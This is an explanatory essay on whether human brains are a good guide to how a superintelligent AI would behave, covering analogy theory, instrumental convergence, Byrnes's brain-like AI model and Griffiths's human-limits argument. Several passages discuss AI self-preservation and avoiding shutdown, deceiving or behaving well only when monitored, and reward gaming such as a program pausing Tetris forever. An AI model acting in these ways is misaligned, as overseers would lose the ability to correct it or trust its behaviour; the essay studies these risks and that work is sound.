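# Does the Human Brain Tell Us How Superintelligent AI Would Behave?

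## What is being compared, and how to test the comparison

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human performance in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has one to study, so people who want to predict what one would want, and what it would do to get it, often reason from the human brain. In a typical exchange, one person expects a superintelligence to want to survive because every known intelligent creature does, and another replies that a chip is not a brain.

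Both speakers need to say more. The first hasn't explained why intelligent creatures want to survive, and so has given no reason to think that intelligence causes the desire. The second has pointed to a difference from the brain without explaining how it bears on survival. A calculator also differs from a brain, but it gets the same answers to sums. Nor is being unlike humans reassuring in itself. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into steps, records four pessimistic speakers who start from the premise that a superintelligence need not be conscious, embodied or similar to a human mind, and who see this strangeness as part of the danger. In another recorded argument, self-preservation depends on whether designers build the system to pursue goals.

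### Materials, intelligence and goals

A *brain analogy* is an inference that an AI will have some trait because human brains, which are also intelligent, have it. The *substrate* of a thinking system is the physical material it runs on, such as neurons or silicon chips. A *constraint* is a limit on the system's speed, energy, lifespan, memory or means of communication. The objection that "a chip is not a brain" is more serious when it is about constraints rather than substrate, because a program can run in many copies, while a brain dies with its body.

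The term "superintelligence" leaves open how much such a system would resemble a brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) required only that it be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He allowed that it might run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and he did not specify whether it would be conscious. In his later work, he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which does not include having good values.

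An agent wants a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to achieve a final goal. For almost everyone, filing a tax return is an instrumental goal. Survival can be either kind. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that people often seem to value their own survival as an end, whereas an artificial agent could place no final value on its survival and still have reason to stay in existence to achieve another goal.

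The same paper contains two claims that recur throughout this subject. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi could exist. The thesis does not cover how likely AI systems are to have any particular goal, and Bostrom allows some exceptions in extreme cases. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

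*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals intact, improving one's own thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources. If orthogonality holds, what people want for its own sake is a poor guide to what an AI would want for its own sake. If convergence also holds, the AI may act to survive anyway, for reasons that don't depend on any resemblance to people.

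### The form of the argument

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the standard form of an argument by analogy. A known case and a new case share certain properties; the known case has some further property; therefore the new case has that property too, or one like it. The brain analogy has this form. The premises of such an argument can be true and the conclusion false. Bartha's example of a weak one is Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets.

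| | Reid's argument | The brain analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Known case | Earth | Human beings |
| New case | Mars | A superintelligence |
| Shared properties | Orbits the sun, has at least one moon, turns on its axis, is subject to gravity | Learns, plans, solves problems in many fields |
| Inferred property | Supports life | Wants to survive |

Adding up the similarities and subtracting the differences doesn't work as a test of such an argument, because many similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

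Some similarities make the conclusion less likely, so merely counting similarities can give the wrong answer. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold makes life less likely.

The strength of an analogy depends on how the properties are connected in the known case. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse argued in 1966 that the shared properties must be causally connected to the inferred one in that case, and that there must be no compelling reason to deny the same kind of connection in the new case. She also ruled out any analogy in which the known differences include something essential. For example, physicists had successfully modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid, but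 on Hesse's account the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

Bartha thinks both conditions are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he suggested that they might also attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points, but the strong correlation was reason enough to try the experiment. Bartha also objects that which differences count as "essential" depends on the conclusion. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways that don't affect a particular geometrical inference.

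His own test keeps the core of Hesse's. In the known case, there must be a clear connection between the shared properties and the inferred one, and no critical difference may stop the same kind of connection from holding in the new case. For predictions about AI, the connection is causal, so the shared properties must produce the trait in the known case, and no known difference may prevent them from producing it in AI.

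An analogy may be meant to make a conclusion probable, or only to show that an idea deserves investigation. The brain analogy easily does the second. People who use it to forecast what a superintelligence will do are attempting the first, and they cannot go straight to an experiment as Franklin did, so their argument depends more on their account of the cause.

### Five places a trait could come from

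The survival argument does badly on this test as it stands. Every known intelligent creature runs on neurons, descends from a long line of survivors and learned to get around in the world by trial and error. Humans also learned from other humans. Because all these features occur together with intelligence in the known cases, observing that intelligent creatures want to survive cannot, on its own, show which feature is responsible. The useful question about any human trait is whether it comes from hardware, evolution, the way brains learn, what people learn from, or simply having goals. The possibilities for the wish to survive are as follows.

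| Source of the trait | How it could produce a wish to survive | What an AI must share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A brain has one body and no spare copy | The same material, or similar limits |
| Evolution | Ancestors that guarded their lives left more descendants | A history of selection that favoured survivors |
| The way brains learn | Reward and pain within a lifetime teach a creature to avoid danger | A learning process that works alike in this respect |
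| What people learn from | Other people's words and example teach that life is worth keeping | Training on the same human material |
| Having goals at all | The dead finish nothing | Goals that reach some way into the future |

The objection that a chip is not a brain is strong if human motives come from the brain's hardware, and much weaker if they come from something else. Bostrom imagines an intelligent alien with a body nothing like ours. Because it evolved, it would not be very surprising if it had motives to do with food, injury, predators and offspring, or even resented free-riders. An artificial mind, he argues, need not care about any of those things for their own sake, and so could be less human-like in its motives than the alien. If he is right about the alien, then our reason for expecting motives of this kind in another mind is that it evolved as we did, and its physical makeup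 matters little.

A trait can have several sources, so showing that an AI lacks one of them doesn't rule out the trait. Suppose evolution gave people their fear of death. An AI that never evolved would lack that fear, but it could still have a reason to keep running if it had work to finish. The trait might take a different form, though, because software has different constraints. Bostrom notes that software agents can easily copy themselves and switch bodies, so preserving one particular machine may matter much less to them than preserving their goals.

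The answer can also differ from trait to trait. Showing that an AI would have reason to gather information doesn't show whether it would envy its rivals.

### Three routes to a prediction

Bostrom thinks we can make predictions about a superintelligent AI even if final goals can vary as freely as the orthogonality thesis holds, and he offers three ways to do so. One is to look at the designers. This approach depends on whether they can build a system that stably pursues the goal they set. If they can, we can learn something about the system before it exists by knowing who they are and what they want.

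A second route is inheritance. Someone might create a digital mind directly from a human template, as in whole brain emulation, which copies a particular brain into software in enough detail to reproduce how it works. Such a mind might keep its template's motives, perhaps even after upgrades had made it superintelligent. Bostrom urges caution even here, since the copying or the upgrades could corrupt those motives.

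The last route relies on convergent instrumental reasons and requires almost no knowledge of the agent's final goals. It should work better the more intelligent the agent is, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to see what would serve its ends. This route lets us forecast an agent's aims but not the methods it would use to pursue them. For example, a superintelligence might seek resources by a method that no human has thought of.

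Reasoning from the human brain is best supported in cases of inheritance, because these involve copying the brain. A system that resembles a brain only in being clever has inherited nothing from it. Systems that learn by predicting human writing fall between the first two routes, since their makers did not copy a brain but people supplied most of what the systems learned from. Bostrom's list, which gives emulation as its example of inheritance, has no separate place for these systems. This is one reason to keep "what people learn from" separate from the other four sources.

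### Silicon minds and consciousness

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a mind needs a brain, and two ideas from that argument bear on the chip. *Functionalism* is the doctrine that a mental state's role in a system determines what kind of state it is, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives an admittedly simplistic example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause the belief that something is wrong, a desire to be out of that state, and wincing. On this view, anything with a state that plays this role is in pain, whether it is made of neurons or silicon.

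*Multiple realizability* is the related claim that different physical states can realize the same kind of mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam brought it into the philosophy of mind in 1967. He thought it very unlikely that humans, birds and octopuses all share a single physical-chemical state whenever they are in pain, and he saw no reason to exclude androids. Jaegwon Kim and John Bickle object that neuroscientists routinely assume that the same mechanisms carry over from one species to another, which would be odd if each species realized mental states differently. That objection has some force for animals but less for machines that nobody has built yet. Still, even if Putnam was right, he showed only that silicon *could* realize mental states. Functionalism does not settle whether a given AI has anything that works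 like a fear of death.

Predicting how an AI will behave doesn't require knowing whether it has a mind. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a machine could reproduce everything a person does and still lack one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that makes the same point. If you analysed a program and found that running it would destroy the human race, learning that it would also be conscious would not change your prediction. Similarly, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that an entirely unconscious system could be dangerous if it could tell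 when people were monitoring it and change its behaviour accordingly.

This holds only "by itself", and VanRullen describes two ways consciousness could still matter. Conscious machines might feel empathy and so be less inclined to harm people. Or some advanced abilities might require consciousness, in which case an unconscious AI would never become capable enough to be a great danger. Both are conjectures. The second faces the problem that defeated the simple survival argument. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) grants that consciousness and intelligence go together in known organisms, but asks whether the link is principled or just an accident of evolution. The evidence is also slightly circular, since people judge which animals are conscious partly by how clever they seem.

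*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) poses a more direct challenge. It argues for building AI that is provably not conscious and knows it. According to the paper, such an AI could ask itself why being shut down should matter and find no answer. That might well persuade an AI that valued its own survival as an end. But the AI would still have an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown, because it needs to stay switched on to finish a calculation whether or not it feels anything.

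## The case for reasoning from the human brain

People who reason from the brain to AI make claims that vary widely in ambition. Some claim only that the brain shows that a thinking machine is possible. Others hold that most questions about minds are questions about intelligence, whatever it runs on. The most ambitious claim is that engineers may one day build AI that learns the way brains do, and that we can infer from that similarity what it would be like.

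### The brain as proof of possibility

A human brain consists of ordinary atoms and runs on roughly 20 watts, about what a dim incandescent bulb uses. It can learn languages, prove theorems and plan a moon landing. So general intelligence is physically possible without exotic physics or large amounts of power.

This needs an argument because people have denied similar things before. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the vitalists, who doubted that lifeless matter could do what living bodies do. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, by purely chemical means, though some historians think this result mattered less than textbooks suggest. Later in the century the physicist Lord Kelvin still wrote that life's influence on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of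 any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". He was baffled because he hadn't seen what biologists later found, including the structure of DNA and the fibres that slide past one another when a muscle contracts.

The essay compares our position on intelligence to Kelvin's. We know the physics of the atoms in a brain, and often the chemistry, but we mostly don't know the higher-level patterns that produce thought. Our ignorance of those patterns is no reason to believe that machines can't think too.

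The human brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, and this argument is about as strong as arguments in this field get. But it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build a machine that intelligent, or that silicon could match the brain's efficiency. It also doesn't prove that superintelligence is possible, though it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped at the highest level of intelligence that physics allows. And the argument gives no information about goals. Hospice nurses and warlords want different things, even though their brains are made of the same material and use about the same power, so neither the material nor the power can explain the difference.

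### Intelligence, whatever it runs on

*Reason About Intelligence, Not AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that most discussions of AI should be about intelligence in general, because they concern matters on which biological and artificial intelligence don't differ. The post accepts that AI can improve itself more easily, can copy itself faster and needs different resources, but argues that anyone who thinks such differences matter to a topic should explain why.

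Reasoning from humans to AI is clearly right for some topics. A mathematician checks an AI's proof the same way she would check a colleague's, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. A more ambitious example is conflict between unequal parties. The post treats corporations and nation states as existing superintelligences, and observes that individuals almost always lose against major corporations, which can hire much larger and better-paid legal teams. People in conflict with a superintelligent AI would be in a similar position.

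Readers objected to the example. One thought that most such organisations are, as a whole, stupider than individual humans in many important ways. Another replied that the comparison deserved to be taken seriously but was only partial, because a corporation is made up of people and so starts with plenty of human values. This reader added that aligning a corporation (getting it to pursue the goals people intend) should, if anything, be far easier than aligning a superintelligent AI, yet our record with corporations is poor.

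The lawsuits are decent evidence about who wins a conflict between unequal sides, but no evidence about whether the stronger side will want one. A corporation gets its aims from its owners, its staff and the law, and an AI might get its aims from none of them. Reasoning about intelligence in general has the same limit. It works fairly well for questions about what an able agent can do, but to predict what the agent will want, we need to know something about the process that shapes its wants.

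### A model of how brains come to want things

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has an account of that process. He thinks predictions should start from an AI's algorithm, because "AI" is far too broad a category. Expecting one AI to resemble another because both are AI is, in his view, like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he predicts a shift to "brain-like" AI, which would use the same algorithmic tricks that let people invent science and carry out big projects. He doesn't mean a copy of anyone's brain or a network that imitates the electrical spikes of neurons, and the AI wouldn't necessarily have human drives.

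In *"Learning from Scratch" in the Brain* (2026), Byrnes hypothesizes that more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex (its folded outer layer), starts out like an untrained neural network or an empty memory. This part of the brain has machinery for learning, but its useful contents come from experience. *Two Subsystems* (2026), the next instalment in the series, adds the hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum to this learning system. The cortex builds a model of the world as it learns to predict the next sensory input.

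A model of the world doesn't motivate action by itself, so Byrnes attributes motivation to a separate "steering" system in the remaining 10% or less of the brain. This system is centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, where evolution built in specific responses. It supplies innate drives, such as the drives to avoid pain and to eat when hungry. *New Version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) argues that every human desire, including compassion and the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from these drives.

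One of Byrnes's reasons comes from AI. MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero, and would never begin to pursue justice. Another reason comes from rodents. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, and others that coordinate parenting and sociability. Byrnes expects the same to hold for humans.

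*Reinforcement learning*, training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, connects the two systems. Byrnes has in mind a variety called "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". The agent uses its world model to predict where a possible action would lead. A learned "critic" estimates how rewarding that would be, the agent acts on plans that score well, and the reward it actually gets corrects the estimate. For example, a mathematician whose proof strategy fails becomes less likely to try it on the next problem of that type. Byrnes thinks people become good at anything, from the piano to real estate, by repeating this process countless times.

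Nobody has fully worked out the brain's version of the algorithm, and researchers don't agree even on the outline. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, praises Byrnes's model as a remarkable synthesis of the literature. Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, accepts that the cortex learns from scratch. But most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would probably reject that idea, because they think evolution built specialised faculties into the mind. If they are right, some human motives may depend on innate faculties that the model leaves out, which would make human motives even harder to reproduce by copying the brain's learning method.

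Programmers would write the reward function of a brain-like AI, and they could put whatever they liked in it. So this version of the brain analogy predicts that an AI would come to want things the way people do, but not necessarily the same things.

Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on neurons, and he expects the algorithm to run on silicon chips. He also thinks the body matters less than people suppose. The Irish author and poet Christopher Nolan won acclaim despite having quadriplegia all his life. If an AI did need some aspect of a body, engineers could give it a virtual body or virtual hormones. A critic who objects that a chip is not a brain therefore has to show that a chip can't run the algorithm, or that the algorithm would behave differently on one.

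### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

In *Why We Should Expect Ruthless Sociopath ASI* (February 2026), a dialogue with a fictional optimist, Byrnes uses this model to argue that we should expect artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be a "ruthless sociopath". By this he means something that lies, cheats and steals whenever doing so serves its ends and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. He agrees with the optimist that this is a strange and specific thing to expect, and that he needs a positive argument for it.

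Byrnes begins with impressive feats, such as an AI founding a company and running it for years, or inventing a new scientific paradigm. An AI couldn't do these things by acting at random, so something must explain how it found the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is *consequentialist planning*, in which the AI wants the future to turn out a certain way and searches for actions that will lead there. The other is *imitative learning*, in which developers train the AI to predict what a skilled person would do, and the AI then does that.

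Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start by learning to predict text, most of it written by people. Byrnes thinks that they get nearly all their abilities this way, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate aren't.

Byrnes argues that brains can't learn like this. When you listen to someone, your brain predicts sounds, but to speak it has to send commands to your larynx, and no simple rule converts the sounds into those commands. A language model needs no such conversion because it outputs the word it predicts. People do copy each other, but Byrnes thinks they do it because they want to. You are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does, and less likely if someone you despise does.

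Byrnes thinks imitation isn't enough to produce a superintelligence, because an imitator can't get far beyond what people already know. He thinks planners can, and his evidence is humans, who invented language, science and industry with the same brain design as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa and no training data from outside. To test whether AI could do the same, he proposes putting millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world to explore, then checking after the equivalent of thousands of years whether they have made comparable progress. He predicts that today's language models would fail. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would compound. To prevent that, they would have to select ideas by their consequences, which reintroduces consequentialist planning.

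Planners cause trouble because they look for whatever works. An AI with the objective "it's good if the human is happy" has a reason to make the human's happiness as certain as possible, perhaps by drugging them. Likewise, the objective "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Programmers have seen harmless versions of this for years. Byrnes mentions PlayFun, a program that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

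He concludes that superintelligence will be ruthless by default, however it is built. If language models keep getting their abilities from imitation, they will never become superintelligent, and somebody will eventually build a different kind of AI that plans. If somebody does turn a language model into a superintelligence, they will do it by giving it the full power of planning. Humans avoid this ruthlessness because evolution gave them social instincts, which in his model are part of the reward function. AI programmers might do something similar, but nobody yet knows what code to write.

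The argument depends heavily on the claim that there are only two explanations, which is its least defended part. When a commenter on the post asked Byrnes to defend it, he answered that if another approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is a fair reason to doubt that a well-known third approach exists, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody will find one. Another commenter noted that people constantly learn from random things that surprise them, which doesn't look like imitation, or much like dangerous planning.

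The step from planning to ruthlessness is also open to doubt. A planner maximises its own internal estimate of how good things are, and one commenter argued that this estimate could in principle come to depend on learned concepts such as loyalty or promise-keeping. But the commenter also noted that a planner that searches hard enough may find actions that score very highly for "loyalty" without being loyal.

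### Human kindness as evidence

The optimist in the dialogue uses the human brain to reach the opposite conclusion. The minds we have met are those of humans and, if they count, language models. Almost none of them are ruthless sociopaths, so the optimist sees no reason to expect the next one to be.

Byrnes replies that minds don't appear out of nowhere, so instead of talking about picking one at random, we have to ask why the kind ones are kind. In his view, people are kind because of their social instincts, and language models are kind because they imitate people. If so, the optimist has less evidence than it seems, because the models' good behaviour derives from ours and isn't an independent case. A planner whose reward function contained nothing like social instincts would lack both of these causes of kindness.

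To show what would be missing, Byrnes describes seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queueing is a way to get it, which is useful if the observer likes ice cream too. Most people also feel sorry for Ahmed when they notice that he looks sad. Byrnes doesn't think a better understanding of Ahmed would produce this response, because hunters and soldiers understand the minds of those they are about to kill.

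Some commenters on the February post thought Byrnes was too generous to humanity, citing factory farming and the Belgian Congo. He answered with a story about an elderly woman alone with her dying daughter in a blizzard. Nobody will ever find out what she does, yet he expects more than 90% of people in her place to comfort the daughter rather than do the dishes. That seems right, and it is good evidence that people care about others for their own sake. But he also accepts that people who are nothing like sociopaths are often callous and cruel, especially towards enemies. This should make optimists uncomfortable, because an AI exactly as kind as we are might treat us as we treat farm animals.

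Human kindness is better used as another proof of possibility. People make long-term plans and build civilisations, and most of them aren't ruthless, so planning and kindness can go together. Byrnes agrees that this is highly suggestive but not that it is conclusive. For all he knows, making a kind person requires a human body, a human community and a childhood at human speed, and giving an AI all of that wouldn't be feasible.

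One commenter thought training could make an AI kind in the way that evolution made us kind. Our ancestors did better when others trusted them, and because people are good at spotting fakes, being sincere worked better than pretending. The commenter suggested that developers could put AI under the same pressure, with equally capable AIs as judges. Byrnes replied that a clever enough ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works for a kind one, including behaving well whenever someone might be watching. He thinks humans turned out differently because evolution had no way to build in a ruthless drive to have grandchildren, and because we aren't good enough at long-term planning for such a drive to succeed.

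The commenter conceded that there would be trouble if an AI grew more capable and the checks on it didn't. Much of this disagreement is therefore about whether the AI's judges can keep up with it. Human evolution is a limited guide to that, because the people trying to deceive and the people trying to catch them had much the same brains.

### Language models that also learn from reward

Developers have already made the distinction between imitators and planners less clear. In 2025, "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards" became a major stage in training language models (AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison 2025). Developers give a model mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward it for solving them. Models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

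In a comment on the February post, Victor Levoso argued that this growing use of reinforcement learning should make Byrnes less sure that the models' abilities come from imitation. Levoso also raised the more hopeful possibility that a language model with added reinforcement learning could become a planner with human-like goals, because it started out as an imitation of people.

Byrnes took up the first point at length in *LLMs Are Still Mostly Powered by Imitative Learning, Not RL* (2026). He argues that imitation contributes far more than reinforcement learning to a model's ability to complete tasks, though he doesn't deny that reinforcement learning makes models much more useful. In his example, which uses invented numbers, an untrained network has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of completing some task, imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Imitation has then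 doubled the chance of success about 322 times, and reinforcement learning about 10 times. Those last 10 doublings still turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

Byrnes's actual evidence is suggestive. Models write out their reasoning as they work, and people can still mostly read it, even though training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep it readable. In experiments from 2025, models without this training could generally solve the same problems as models with it if they had about a thousand tries. Byrnes warns that these experiments are out of date and didn't use the best models, and he cites a rival paper in which only the reward-trained models could solve some problems.

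However, counting doublings is a poor way to find out about a model's goals. One commenter noted that a model learns facts from text, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, that have no bearing on whether it is safe. A much smaller amount of learning could change what the model is trying to do. Byrnes agreed with most of this. So even if he is right about where the abilities come from, a language model's goals could have moved far from human ones. He expects reinforcement learning to dilute the niceness that models get from imitation, though he doesn't know how fast. He thinks it is a bad sign for models that get much more reinforcement learning if a comparatively small amount already causes obvious problems.

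Language models have recently produced new results on open questions in mathematics, which is a harder problem for his view. Byrnes replies that solving a problem is different from building a field. Mathematicians with the right background could quickly follow a model's result on the unit distance conjecture because it fitted concepts they already had, whereas a student needs years to absorb what number theorists built up over two centuries. He thinks reinforcement learning can in principle do something on that scale, as when AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, overtook centuries of human ideas about those games in 72 hours of training. The distinction is reasonable, but it sets a very high bar. Most mathematicians never build a field either, and Byrnes accepts that an AI could be dangerous without building one.

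Levoso also asked whether a model could learn, by imitation, the process people use to invent things, including their social instincts. Byrnes thinks not. In his view, a model can imitate Joe before and after a month of studying category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), but it can't imitate how Joe changes during that month well enough to teach itself a subject nobody has invented yet. Levoso disagrees with Byrnes about what these systems can do but reaches a similar conclusion. He guesses that language models with reinforcement learning, and perhaps a better memory, could pass the sealed-box test, but that developers would probably make them ruthless by accident.

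Another commenter on the February post was more hopeful, and put the chance of ending up with "nice AIs" above 50%. Developers already train models to have a particular character, and they could keep doing so while a model learns new things. The model might also interpret new experiences through its existing values, as people often do. Byrnes doubts that the character would survive centuries' worth of learning. He thinks a system that keeps teaching itself needs some objective to keep it on track, and that the objective would gradually override the character. The main question is whether an AI's existing values can help determine what it learns next, or whether success at the objective eventually determines everything.

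Byrnes has described some results that would confuse him. He would "definitely" feel confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning from a random start, with no imitation, and the model wasn't ruthless. He would "probably" feel confused if a language model had so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was no longer recognisable as any language, and it still wasn't ruthless. He adds that feeling confused is a weaker reaction than changing his mind.

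## The case that different physical limits make the brain a poor guide

Byrnes expects silicon chips to be able to run the brain's learning algorithm. Even if he is right, the resulting mind might not be much like a person. Unlike a brain, a program can learn for longer than a human lifetime, spread across more hardware and exist in thousands of copies. If human minds work the way they do because of the brain's limits, they may be a poor guide to a mind without those limits.

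Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, makes the most careful version of this argument in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). He starts from three limits that affect every problem a human mind solves: people have limited time to learn, a single brain with fixed computing capacity, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. These limits make each other worse. A programmer short of time can use more computers, but a person can't add a second brain and has to communicate with other people to use theirs. Griffiths tries to derive some of the best-known features of human intelligence from these limits.

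### Limited time

People have to learn to recognise a tiger from a few examples because they would not survive thousands of encounters. Even in safer surroundings, the length of a human life affects how people should learn. Information is more useful to someone who will have many chances to use it, so people should explore when young and rely on what they know when old. The best age to switch depends on how long people live. Lifespan also limits how much people can learn from, since even a whole lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience.

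With so little data, people need good *inductive bias*, which means everything apart from the data that influences what a learner concludes. Under Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising beliefs after seeing data, a learner should give each hypothesis a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by how strongly it predicted the data. The starting probability therefore matters a great deal after three examples, but usually hardly matters after a billion.

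Griffiths said on the Mindscape podcast in February 2026 that a child learns to use language in about five years, whereas the text used to train a large language model is equivalent to 5,000 to 50,000 years of continuous speech. He thinks evolution makes up for part of the difference. Children also learn about the world in other ways, and they use words to get things they want.

Developers can lift this limit by collecting more data, which Griffiths notes has often worked better than trying to engineer good inductive biases. A machine can therefore become very able without learning quickly, but it may not learn the same thing as a person. In the podcast interview *BI 233 Tom Griffiths* (Brain Inspired, 2026), he predicts that AI systems will do well on problems like those in their training data but depart from human behaviour on unfamiliar ones, because their inductive biases differ from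 ours. For example, GPT-4, a 2023 language model, counted the letters in a string more accurately when there were 30 than when there were 29, because the number 30 appears more often on the internet. Newer systems have ways around that particular problem.

Griffiths discusses how AI systems solve problems, and extending the argument to their values is a further step. If their values diverged from human values in the same way, an AI's kindness in familiar situations would be weak evidence of how it would behave in new ones.

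Engineers can also restore the limit on data. In *meta-learning*, an inner loop trains a network on each of many tasks, with only a little data for each, while an outer loop adjusts the network's starting state so that the inner loop does better. Griffiths compares the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to learning within a lifetime. Artificial networks can therefore learn from little data too, if their builders have a reason to want it.

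### Limited computation

People can't add processing power when a problem is hard, so they have to use what they have efficiently. Griffiths thinks this is why they break problems into parts, and one of his examples is the Rubik's cube. Researchers have used a great deal of computing to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any scrambled cube, but the shortest solutions have little structure and fill a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. Their whole method fits in a short booklet: they memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work towards intermediate goals, such as completing one side.

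The general theory behind this is *rational metareasoning*. Classical decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility, however much thinking that takes. A metareasoner chooses how to think as well, and looks for the computation that makes this quantity as large as possible:

*expected utility of the action that the computation recommends − cost of the computation*

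If thinking were free, the second term would disappear and the agent should keep thinking for as long as doing so improved its choice.

Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, uses this theory to explain why people worry too much about sharks. Someone deciding whether to go snorkelling can imagine only a few of the things that might happen. If they imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability, they would nearly always leave out the rare disaster. Giving extreme outcomes extra attention is safer, even though it makes them seem more likely than they are. Similarly, people who can plan only five years ahead may do better by being optimistic when choosing a 20-year career. These examples concern attitudes as well as abilities, so they are more relevant to what an AI would want than the Rubik's cube example is. An agent that could consider millions of outcomes, or plan much further ahead, would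 have less use for either bias.

Griffiths argues that an agent with enough computation wouldn't need subgoals, because it could plan all the way to its final goal. He thinks this is why some of AI systems' Go moves look alien to experts. These moves slightly improve the chance of winning many turns later, but serve no nearer purpose that an expert can name. But real machines have limited computation, and today's language models often work through hard problems in steps.

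A sufficiently powerful AI might plan all the way to its final goal without setting instrumental goals, which are a kind of subgoal, but it would still have to take the steps that lead there. If its best plan involves acquiring money, it will acquire money, whether or not it represents "get money" as a separate aim. The main difference is that people watching it might find its purpose harder to recognise.

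### Limited communication

When a tiger eats an expert on tigers, most of that person's expertise is lost. Griffiths points out that being eaten might not be so bad for an intelligent system that could first transfer its data to another copy of itself.

People get around the limit with what he calls cumulative cultural evolution. Writing preserves knowledge beyond one lifetime, and companies and scientific journals let people specialise and combine their results. Teaching gives the best available data to learners who are short of time. Language is the closest people can come to copying information between brains. Some researchers suggest that sentences are made of reusable parts because people have so little time to pass knowledge on.

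Griffiths models this process with the *particle filter*, an algorithm for spreading a calculation across many processors. Each person holds one hypothesis, and people in the next generation prefer to learn from those whose hypotheses best explained their own observations. Over time, the mixture of beliefs in the population comes to approximate the answer a single ideal reasoner would reach with all the data, even though no individual has seen all of it.

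Machines that can transfer data directly don't need language or teaching to share what they know, so Griffiths thought in 2020 that they might lack both. He was right that they don't need language, but today's most capable AI systems use it all the time, because they learned from human writing and people want to talk to them. So a machine can pick up a trait from people even if it doesn't share their need for it.

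The limits also can't fully explain human culture. Griffiths says that all vertebrates share them, but other vertebrates haven't developed science. The limits explain why culture is so useful to people, but something else must explain why people were able to develop it.

Griffiths still defends the overall argument. In the Brain Inspired interview he calls AI "a different kind of intelligence" and objects to the word "superhuman" because it suggests that AI is like us but further along a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also reject the idea of a single scale. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with surprising errors that few people would make, sometimes in the same field.

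### How current machines compare

Two recent papers describe in more detail how the limits differ. *Hostages* (2026) gives rough figures for brains and for the largest artificial networks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, lists the advantages of digital systems.

| | A human brain | A large AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses | 10¹¹–10¹² parameters |
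| Words met in learning | 10⁸–10⁹ by adulthood | About 10¹³ words or tokens (pieces of words) |
| Power | About 20 watts | Megawatts for months, in training |
| Running time | One lifetime | Can stop, restart and move to new hardware |
| Copying | Impossible | Exact, including memories |

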